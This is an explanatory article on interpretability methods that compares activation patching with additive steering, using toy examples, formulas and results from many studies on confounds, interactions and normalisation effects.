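# Causal controls in activation patching: replacing activations versus adding a direction

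## What do researchers do when they patch an activation or add a direction?

Activation patching and activation steering are two ways of editing a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Neither changes the model's trained weights. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processed a different text. In activation steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the existing activation. Both methods are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. After making either edit, the researcher lets the model finish its computation and compares the output with that of an unedited run.

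### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for running patching experiments, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, which the model's layers then revise in turn. In GPT-2 XL, an older model used in much of the early work, the vector at each token position has 1,600 entries.

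The running vector at a position is its residual stream. A layer does not rewrite the stream; it adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the update at each token position as

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention does the moving of information between positions, and only in one direction: a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head contributes its own vector to the sum. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits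 into probabilities for the next token.

A researcher can specify an activation by its layer, token position and component, which can be the whole residual stream, one attention head's output or one MLP's output. Together, these three define the site of an intervention.

### Replacing an activation

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment runs the model three times. In the donor run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and predicts "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the recipient run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and predicts "Rome". In the edited run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one chosen site with the stored one. Later layers then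 receive an Eiffel Tower activation at that site and Colosseum activations elsewhere. If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the imported activation was sufficient to move it in that context.

Lincroft and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with both prompts lengthened to end in "the city of". They copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum", which changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This single result does not establish that the model holds the relevant information only at that site, or that the same site matters for another pair of landmarks. In practice, researchers sweep the patch across layers, positions and many prompt pairs to map where it has an effect.

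The choice of donor prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect the language (English), the landmark (the Colosseum), and the fact that the sentence states a location. Researchers can change only the landmark by using a donor prompt about the Louvre, or only the language by using an Italian prompt about the Colosseum. Patching a component that responds identically to the original and donor prompts will show no effect, however much that component contributes to the answer.

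Researchers can also copy activations in either direction between a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and one that does not. Copying from the first prompt into the second ("denoising") tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the second into the first ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A alone restores the output, and corrupting A alone leaves it unchanged.

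### Measuring the effect

A patch rarely flips the answer cleanly, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual choice is the answer margin, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". (The difference in log-probabilities gives the same number, since converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from both.) Zhang and Nanda then express the effect as a fraction of the gap between the two unedited runs:

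fraction recovered = (edited margin − recipient margin) ÷ (donor margin − recipient margin)

Suppose the margin is −4 in the recipient run, +4 in the donor run and +2 in the edited run. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 units between the recipient and donor margins, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and a score of 1 means it brought the margin to the donor's value. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside this range. In this example, an edited margin of +6 would score 1.25.

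Some studies apply the same formula to the probability of the correct answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports the percentage of lost probability that restoring an activation recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started, so probabilities exaggerate the effect of a component that happens to push the answer past a threshold. The margin is also unaffected by components that raise both candidates equally, such as one that raises the logits of city names in general.

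### Adding a direction

An additive intervention needs no donor run for each recipient. The researcher prepares one vector in advance and uses it on every prompt. In the version that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy or refusal. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that exhibits the behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that exhibits its opposite. The team ran the model on both versions, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, and averaged:

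direction = mean activation over the positive set − mean activation over the negative set

Because the two versions of a question share their wording, much of what is specific to that question should cancel in the subtraction. The result is a mean-difference direction. To find the best place to add it, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on 50 held-out questions and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The edit itself is a single line:

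edited activation = original activation + strength × direction

They applied it at every token position after the user's prompt. A negative strength pushes the model the other way.

Steering the larger model at layer 13 with strength +1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, in which the model accepts changes to itself, from 0.57 to 0.83, and strength −1 lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked less well, and adding it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Human readers and GPT-4 both judged that larger strengths degraded open-ended writing, so the team limited the range of strengths.

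Researchers differ in where they add the direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) takes its direction from the position just before the answer and adds it back only there. It fixes the layer, position and strength before collecting any test answers, because a researcher who tunes the strength on the test questions can find an effect just by trying enough values. Adding a direction involves no donor run, so there is no donor margin to set the top of the scale, and the natural measure is the change from the unedited run.

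### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues used both operations, replacing activations to find the relevant parts of the model and adding a direction to use them. They began with in-context learning. A model shown a list of words, each paired with its opposite, and then a new word will usually supply the new word's opposite. They wanted to know which components carry the task from the examples to the point of prediction.

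For each attention head, the researchers averaged the head's output at the last token over many prompts demonstrating the task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer illustrated any rule. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Each head's score was this rise averaged over tasks and prompts. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 highest-scoring of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

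To test it, they added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained a query word and no examples. Across six tasks, adding it at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the summed head outputs raised accuracy to only 9.5%, so most of the gain came from selecting the heads. The accuracies cover only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten worked examples, so they are best read as the share of that ability that the vector recovers.

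Later work keeps the same method but changes how heads are selected. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selects heads separately for each task, using from 16 heads in the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models it studies to 80 in the largest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, ranking them by how far their output on task prompts differs from what ordinary text would predict.

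### Origins and names

Researchers began replacing activations in language models under several names, each tied to a different question. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find the components responsible, they left "nurse" in the text and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it took when the text had "man". The resulting change in the pronoun probabilities is the component's indirect effect, a term from the statistics of causal mediation.

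Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used what they called interchange interventions to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first compute the sum of the first two at some internal location. To test this hypothesis, researchers would run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace that location's contents with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

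Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens rather than writing a second prompt, then restored activations from the undamaged run one at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

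Researchers first used steering to control what models generate. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and used these vectors to shift the topic, sentiment and toxicity of generated text. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Researchers studying function vectors again used addition to explain models, by testing whether a vector represents a task.

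Researchers have never settled on terms for these methods. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that some authors also use the term for ablation, in which a researcher replaces an activation with zeros, an average or noise, and that others include edits closer to steering. They propose keeping it for interchange interventions. Here, activation patching likewise means fully replacing the recipient's activation at a site with the donor's. Additive intervention means adding a fixed vector, such as a mean difference or a function vector, at a chosen strength.

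### Transfer or disturbance

In the invented example, the margin is −4 for the recipient and +4 for the donor. If a patch carries no information about Paris but disrupts the computation so that the model no longer prefers either city, the margin rises to 0 and the fraction recovered is 0.5. This happens because the recipient run starts with a high probability on "Rome", so almost any damage that flattens the predictions will lower that probability and improve the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether the score for "Paris" rose or only the score for "Rome" fell.

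Adding a direction has the same problem. A large enough vector can change a model's output regardless of what it encodes, and the poor writing at high strengths suggests that steering can disrupt the model as well as direct it. Either kind of edit may also produce an internal state that no ordinary text would. A changed output therefore doesn't show whether the edit transferred the information being tested or only disrupted the model.

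## What exactly changes when an activation is replaced rather than shifted?

Replacement and addition look like different operations, but in both cases the researcher ends up adding a vector to the recipient's activation. Call the recipient's activation *r* and the donor's activation *d*. Full replacement gives

edited activation = d = r + (d − r)

so overwriting *r* with *d* is the same as adding the paired difference, d − r. An additive intervention gives r + a·v, where *v* is one vector used on every recipient and *a* is the chosen strength. The two methods differ in where the added vector comes from and in what it contains.

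### The two parts of a patch

Suppose the model represents the variable under test along a single direction, and let *u* be a vector of length one pointing that way. The dot product u·r is then the recipient's value of the variable, and u·d is the donor's. The paired difference splits into two parts:

d − r = (u·d − u·r) u + remainder

A full patch applies both the part along *u*, which is the change the researcher wants to test, and the remainder. The remainder is everything else that differs between the two runs at that site, such as the topic or the wording.

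In a toy model, each activation has three coordinates, (variable, topic, other). The later layers output variable × topic, so the third coordinate has no effect. The recipient is (−1, 4, 2), which gives an output of −4. The donor is (1, −3, 0), which gives −3.

Replacing the recipient's activation with the donor's therefore changes the output by only +1, even though it moves the variable from −1 to +1. With the recipient's own topic in place, the same move would have raised the output from −4 to +4. The patch also brings in the donor's topic, which cancels almost all of that effect. A researcher could easily conclude from the small change, wrongly, that the variable hardly matters here.

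Replacing an activation can just as easily produce the opposite error, where the variable seems to have been transferred successfully although it never changed. For example, the same-content donor (−1, −3, 0) has a variable that already matches the recipient's. Pasting it in changes the output by +7, to +3, which flips its sign.

The fraction-recovered score is 1 for both donors, so it can't distinguish these cases. The toy output depends only on the patched site, so after patching it always equals the donor's output. In a real transformer, other token positions still hold the recipient's content, so the edited output usually differs from the donor's.

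### Setting a value and shifting a value

Replacement is what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a hard intervention. It sets a quantity to a constant, whatever the model would otherwise have computed there. Any recipient activation patched with the donor above becomes (1, −3, 0). Later layers can recover the recipient's original topic only if another position or an unpatched component also carries it.

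Adding a direction shifts the recipient's original activation instead of overwriting it. With v = (2, 0.5, 0) and a strength of 1, the recipient becomes (1, 4.5, 2) and the output rises to +4.5. The variable moves by the same 2 units as in the full patch, but the recipient's topic barely changes.

Vectors like *v* typically have a small topic entry because of how researchers build them. Suppose a second pair consists of the recipient (−1, −4, 0) and the donor (1, 4, 2). The difference is (2, 8, 2) for this pair and (2, −7, −2) for the original pair, and the average of the two is (2, 0.5, 0). When the two prompt sets come in matched pairs, a mean-difference direction is the average of the vectors that full patches would have added. The change in the variable is the same in every pair, so averaging preserves it. The topic differences, −7 and 8, mostly cancel and leave an average of 0.5.

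The drawback is that *v* is the same whatever value the recipient already has. For example, a recipient with activation (1, 4, 2) already has the target value and gives an output of +4. Adding *v* changes the activation to (3, 4.5, 2) and the output to +13.5. The variable is now 3, although it is only ever −1 or +1 on ordinary inputs. Replacement cannot overshoot in this way, because the model reached every donor value on some input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also point out that steering can move an activation along a direction on which all inputs have the same value, where an interchange would do nothing.

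Adding a direction also requires the researcher to choose a strength, while fully replacing an activation does not. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) test both kinds of edit. Their full patches have no strength setting, but they draw the strength of their mean-difference edits at random, in one group from between 0.1 and 5. In the toy model, doubling the strength of *v* raises the output from +4.5 to +15, and the formula sets no limit on the strength. A researcher can weaken a patch by moving the activation only part of the way from *r* to *d*, but the donor still fixes the endpoint. Halfway along, the toy activation is (0, 0.5, 1) and the output is 0.

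### Replacing only one direction

A subspace patch applies the part of the paired difference that lies along the chosen direction and drops the remainder. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the one-dimensional case as

edited activation = r + (u·d − u·r) u

In the toy model this produces (1, 4, 2) and an output of +4. The edit sets the variable to the donor's value, as full replacement does, but keeps the rest of the recipient's activation, as addition does. It changes nothing when the donor and recipient already have the same value for the variable, so the recipient at +1 stays at +1. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the same operation directional activation patching.

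*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which rotates the activation into new coordinates, copies the chosen coordinates from the donor, and rotates back. The paper uses a small network to show why the rotation matters. The network has two hidden neurons and answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1, by checking whether the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs.

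On the input (0, 1), the two neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94. To make the network compute as if its first input were 1, a researcher might copy the first neuron's value, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1). The sum is then 1.54 and the network still outputs "false", because the first input is encoded across both neurons. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate, and reapplies the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the output changes to "true".

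In a language model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by using gradient descent to search for the rotation under which patches have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can also find a direction that changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Even a modest error in the direction can make a subspace patch fail. Suppose the researcher patches along *v*, which points 14 degrees away from the true variable axis. Measured along *v*, the recipient's value is 0 and the donor's is only 0.24, because the donor's much lower topic value offsets its higher variable value. The patch moves the activation to about (−0.76, 4.06, 2), and the output is −3.1, whereas adding the same vector at full strength gave +4.5. The error affects the patch more because the patch's size depends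 on the difference between the two runs along *v*, which now includes part of their topic difference of 7.

### Clamping and directional ablation

Clamping also sets one coordinate and leaves the rest alone, but the researcher chooses the value *c* instead of taking it from a donor:

edited activation = r + (c − u·r) u

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the clamp as ordinary addition followed by subtracting the activation's original component along the direction. Directional ablation is a clamp with *c* = 0. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use the general form, which removes the activation's projection onto several directions at once. The table shows each edit applied to the original recipient and to the recipient that already has the target value, with (1, −3, 0) as the donor where one is needed.

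| Edit | Result for (−1, 4, 2) | Output (was −4) | Result for (1, 4, 2) | Output (was +4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | (1, −3, 0) | −3 | (1, −3, 0) | −3 |
| Subspace patch on the variable | (1, 4, 2) | +4 | (1, 4, 2) | +4 |
| Clamp the variable to +1 | (1, 4, 2) | +4 | (1, 4, 2) | +4 |
| Directional ablation of the variable | (0, 4, 2) | 0 | (0, 4, 2) | 0 |
| Add *v* at strength 1 | (1, 4.5, 2) | +4.5 | (3, 4.5, 2) | +13.5 |

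Removing a value and importing a different one are separate tests, even when the direction is right. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which the components' contributions add up and the output depends on them linearly. Patching a component moves the output by the difference between donor and recipient, whereas ablating it moves the output by the recipient's own level. In one construction, each of several components contributes −0.5 in the recipient and +1 in the donor, and the recipient's margin is −1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5 to the margin and flips the answer. Ablating one adds only 0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who ran only the ablations would conclude that every component is dispensable.

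The difference between shifting and clamping matters more when a model generates long outputs. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) concerns a text-to-speech model, which continues from the audio it has already produced. Adding a direction at every step makes the shifts accumulate, because each edited step becomes part of the input to the next. A clamp changes the activation less when it is already close to the target, and repeating the clamp has no further effect.

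Clamping a coordinate, which means pinning it to one value at every token, also removes its natural variation. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) compares clamping with shifting the coordinate by a constant, in models that go on reasoning in a mode meant to switch reasoning off. At the same dose, the shift removed more of the leaked reasoning and caused fewer degenerate repetitions than the clamp, though still more than the unedited model produced. The paper attributes the clamp's poorer result to the loss of token-to-token variation.

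Researchers also clamp features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate an activation as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) set one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to a chosen value and added back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Interesting results typically required values outside the feature's observed range, so a clamp does not guarantee an ordinary value. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found clamping worse on average than addition for such features, though the gap narrowed in the larger of two models. It also tested a one-sided clamp that acts only when the feature is below its target.

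### Why the parts of a patch do not add up

In the toy example, changing only the variable raises the output by 8, and changing only the rest raises it by 7. Changing both raises it by only 1, which is 14 less than the sum of the separate effects. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has happened. Moving the variable from −1 to +1 adds 8 to the output when the topic is the recipient's 4, but subtracts 6 when it is the donor's −3.

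If the toy model added its coordinates instead of multiplying them, they would not interact. The full patch would change the output by −5 and the same-content donor would change it by −7, so subtracting the second change from the first would recover the variable's true contribution of +2. When the coordinates are multiplied, the same subtraction gives 1 − 7 = −6, which is the variable's correct effect in the donor's context but has the opposite sign from its effect in the recipient's.

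Many transformer operations behave more like the product. Attention multiplies queries by keys and uses the result to weight value vectors, and MLPs pass their inputs through nonlinear functions. Patching an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the MLP's output changes even though nobody edited it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyze how this affects patching estimates. They consider a single component, such as an attention head, and everything that bypasses it through the residual stream. Their definition uses four runs: the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt, the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation (denoising), and the clean prompt with its corrupted activation (noising).

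interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

In the toy model, the variable serves as the component and the donor's prompt as the clean prompt. The four outputs give an interaction of −3 − 4 − 3 + (−4) = −14. Denoising measures an effect of +8 and noising an effect of −6. In general, the noising estimate equals the denoising estimate plus the interaction, and here −6 = 8 + (−14). Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR circuits to explain why the two tests disagree, and these circuits are special cases of this relation.

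The same paper proves how large the interaction can be:

interaction = change in the component × average curvature × change in the rest

Curvature here means how much the output's sensitivity to the component changes as the rest of the activation changes. For the toy product, the curvature is 1 everywhere, so 2 × 1 × (−7) again gives −14. A greater distance between the two runs therefore allows a larger interaction but doesn't guarantee one. If the later computation is linear between the two activations, the interaction is zero at any distance. The team tested this in GPT-2 small by gradually moving the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

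The choice of prompts affects which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts differ in one word. The researchers also used indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three different names, so that none was repeated, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

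One head that copies the correct name to the output had an average denoising effect of +2.575, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction of −2.281 hid most of this effect under noising, where the head scored only +0.294 and ranked twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name had the reverse pattern. Restoring any one of them on its own did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name to detect, yet all nine ranked in the top 26 by noising effect.

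Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit with corrupted ones lowered the margin by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but they shift it towards the wrong name once the circuit's activations are replaced.

Making the prompts more similar reduces these interactions, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt variations for exploratory work. But patching then misses some components. With the name-swapping prompts, four heads that help track the repeated name would drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the three-name prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise measuring the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it.

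Tests on artificial models can be falsely reassuring here. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled from short programs, with each program variable stored in its own directions. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and input pair.

Adding a vector has the same problem, because its effect also depends on the recipient. Even the vector (2, 0, 0), which changes only the first coordinate, raises the toy output by 8 when the topic is 4 and lowers it by 6 when the topic is −3. The average effect over many prompts could therefore be near zero even though the variable matters in every one of them.

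### What layer normalisation does to an added vector

In most current models, attention and MLP blocks read a normalised copy of the residual stream. The common version of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. In both cases, the copy depends on the vector's direction but not its length, so doubling the whole residual stream would leave the next block's input unchanged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) notes that a block therefore cannot scale its contribution to match the stream's size, so the contribution can become negligible when the stream is longer.

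After normalisation, an added vector therefore changes even the coordinates where it is zero. The toy recipient (−1, 4, 2) has a length of 4.58. Adding *v* increases the length to 5.02, so the normalised third coordinate falls from 0.44 to 0.40, although *v* is zero there. Replacing the full residual stream avoids this distortion because it copies the donor's length as well as its direction, so the next block receives exactly the donor's normalised activation at that position.

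*Chaos in reason* (2026) shows that when a small vector is added to an activation, RMSNorm removes the part that points along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's size. The same vector at the same strength therefore has less effect where the residual stream activation is larger. A single extreme coordinate is enough to cause this. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows that such a coordinate increases the divisor and shrinks all the other coordinates.

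*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those for neighbouring layers, and traces the problem to layer 25's input normalisation. Inserting a vector after the normalisation instead of before it recovered most of the lost performance.

Normalisation also limits the effect of increasing the strength. Suppose the toy model divides each activation by its length before multiplying variable by topic. The recipient's output then rises from −0.19 without *v* to 0.18 when *v* is added at strength 1. It peaks at about 0.47 near strength 4, then falls towards 0.24, the value that every recipient's output approaches as *v* dominates the activation.

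*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the corresponding result for transformers steered at every token position. The residual stream carries the added vector to the last layer, while normalisation bounds the later blocks' response to it. As the strength grows, the model's output depends less on the prompt and approaches what the vector alone would produce. In the paper's experiments, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector at strength 200 included "happiness" and "laughter". The model's prediction error on ordinary text levelled off at large strengths, as the proof implies. Addition therefore preserves the recipient's content only while the added vector is small compared with the activation, and when the vector is much larger, addition erases that content much as replacement does.

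## What else does a donor activation carry into the recipient?

An activation depends on every token up to its position, so overwriting it brings in much more than the variable under test. A content mismatch is any difference, other than that variable, between what the patch brings in and the recipient's context. The donor may discuss a different topic, use different words, place the key token at a different position, or lead to a different answer or answer format. The new activation can also conflict with the recipient's earlier tokens, which keep their original activations and still affect later layers.

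### Topic, wording and format

Two prompts can pose the same task and still be poor donors for each other. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts that override a word's usual meaning with a stated definition. Patching three positions from a donor built on the same item recovered essentially all of the behaviour, with scores near or above 1. When the researchers instead took one of the three activations, at the definition's target, from a different item, mean recovery became negative, so the mismatched patch was worse than no patch.

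Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured how much of the effect of replacing a name carries over when only the question changes. For example, in a question about who developed the software SLIB, replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" shifts the model towards "Oracle Corporation", JDeveloper's developer, and away from "Java", its programming language. The team recorded how such a replacement changes the activations in one question, added that change to a question about the other attribute, and compared the result with replacing the name there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the transferred change gave 49% less error than predicting no effect, but most of what it reproduced was a shift common to both questions. On the part specific to each question, it did 11.4% worse than predicting no effect.

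The donor's output format can carry over too. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for antonyms from ordinary English prompts, French prompts and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, they added each vector to prompts that mix English antonym examples with English–French translation examples. Without a vector, the model tends to translate the query. For the query "salty", the vector from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux". The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format start with one. These vectors are sums of average head outputs, so replacing the same heads' outputs with those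 from a multiple-choice donor would probably also make the bracket more likely.

### How the content changes with depth

Early in the network, an activation mostly reflects the token at its own position. By the last layers, the activation at the final position mostly reflects the token the model is about to produce. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, mapped the change by patching the residual stream at the last token of question-answering prompts. Suppose the recipient tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name, while the donor tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the outcome depends on where the patch goes:

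- Before layer 13, the patch changes nothing and the model answers "Bob".
- At layers 15 and 16, it answers "Paris", which is the donor's question applied to the recipient's story.
- After layer 27, it answers "Valencia", the donor's own answer.

Only the middle patch transfers the request, but a researcher who measured only whether the answer changed would count the late patch as equally successful. Variengien and Winsor found the middle result in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they studied. It held even when the donor's question came before its story and the recipient's question came after its story, so the patched state encodes the question's content rather than its position.

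Whether a layer is too early or too late to patch also depends on the token. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patches distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Patching the reasoning token that decides the answer stops having an effect in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the final answer tokens starts to have one.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a source-indexing error in StableLM-2 that made every patch insert a nearly final state from the correct run, whatever the patch's nominal layer. Recovery was uniform across layers and exceeded 1, which, taken at face value, would make every layer look decisive.

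### When a patch copies the answer

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) designed prompts that distinguish transferring a variable from copying an answer. Each prompt contains a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages, then a passage, then a question asking which letter matches the passage's language. Suppose the recipient's passage is Japanese and its table gives Japanese the letter K and Swedish the letter V. The donor's passage is Swedish, and its table gives Swedish the letter Z. A patch that carries the language should produce V, because the recipient's table is still in place, whereas one that carries the donor's finished answer should push the model towards Z.

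Mazaheri patched the residual stream at the last tokens of the prompt in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, and made the model choose among the recipient's four letters. The score is how often the model chose the predicted letter, minus the average rate at which it chose the other two wrong letters. The ranges below cover three ways of pairing donors with recipients.

| Patched layer | Score for the predicted letter | Share keeping the recipient's original answer |
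|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | about 0 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 36 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.81 |
| 39 | 0.30–0.40 | 0.55 |
| 42 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 0.23–0.34 | 0.45 |
| 48–57 | 0.14–0.32 | 0.17–0.21 |

At layers 48–57, between 30% and 46% of the choices fell on the two letters that neither passage predicts, compared with fewer than a tenth at layer 39, even though the scores at layers 48–57 look respectable. Mazaheri argues that a deep patch replaces all of the recipient's late computation and, from layer 51 on, produces the donor's letter without transferring the language at all.

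There is some direct evidence that copying the donor's answer inflates the result at layer 57, the deepest of the three layers, but has little effect at the other two. In 8 of 60 pairs, the donor's own answer was the predicted letter, so a copied answer would have counted as a success. Dropping those pairs lowered the result at layer 57 from 0.367 to 0.288, but barely changed it at layer 39 (0.433 to 0.442) or layer 48 (0.483 to 0.481).

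Mazaheri's main safeguard is to discount any patch that leaves few of the recipient's original answers. This is a limited test, because a perfect transfer would also remove the original answer. In Gemma-4-31B-it, patching layer 40 of 62 gave scores of 0.55–0.65 and left only 9–15% of the original answers. Mazaheri calls this the largest copying signal in the study. But with four options, those figures mean that the model chose the predicted letter about two-thirds of the time or more, and a copied answer would match that letter only when the two tables agreed. The result fits a successful transfer of the language at least as well as copying. Counting the donor's own letter separately would show which explanation is right.

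### Tokens the patch leaves alone

Patches at layer 33 failed in the same Qwen model for a different reason. They did install the donor's language, but it had disappeared by layers 46–51. About half of the effect survived when the patch was made at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. Mazaheri suspects that later layers attended to the recipient's unedited passage and recomputed the original language. The study did not test this by hiding the passage after an early patch, and later layers might instead have just overwritten the patch.

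*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides better evidence for re-reading, from a smaller model called Laya. Laya chooses among options that each have a name and a description, and it computes each option's score at a marker token. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version often followed the name instead of the description. Copying in the markers' activations from the original prompt fixed this only when done at layer 16 or later, out of 28. Blocking attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14–17 cut the rate of following the name from 67% to 16%. A marker restored before those layers can still read the wrong name in them. Laya is an encoder, whose tokens can attend in both directions, so the layer numbers don't carry over to ordinary language models.

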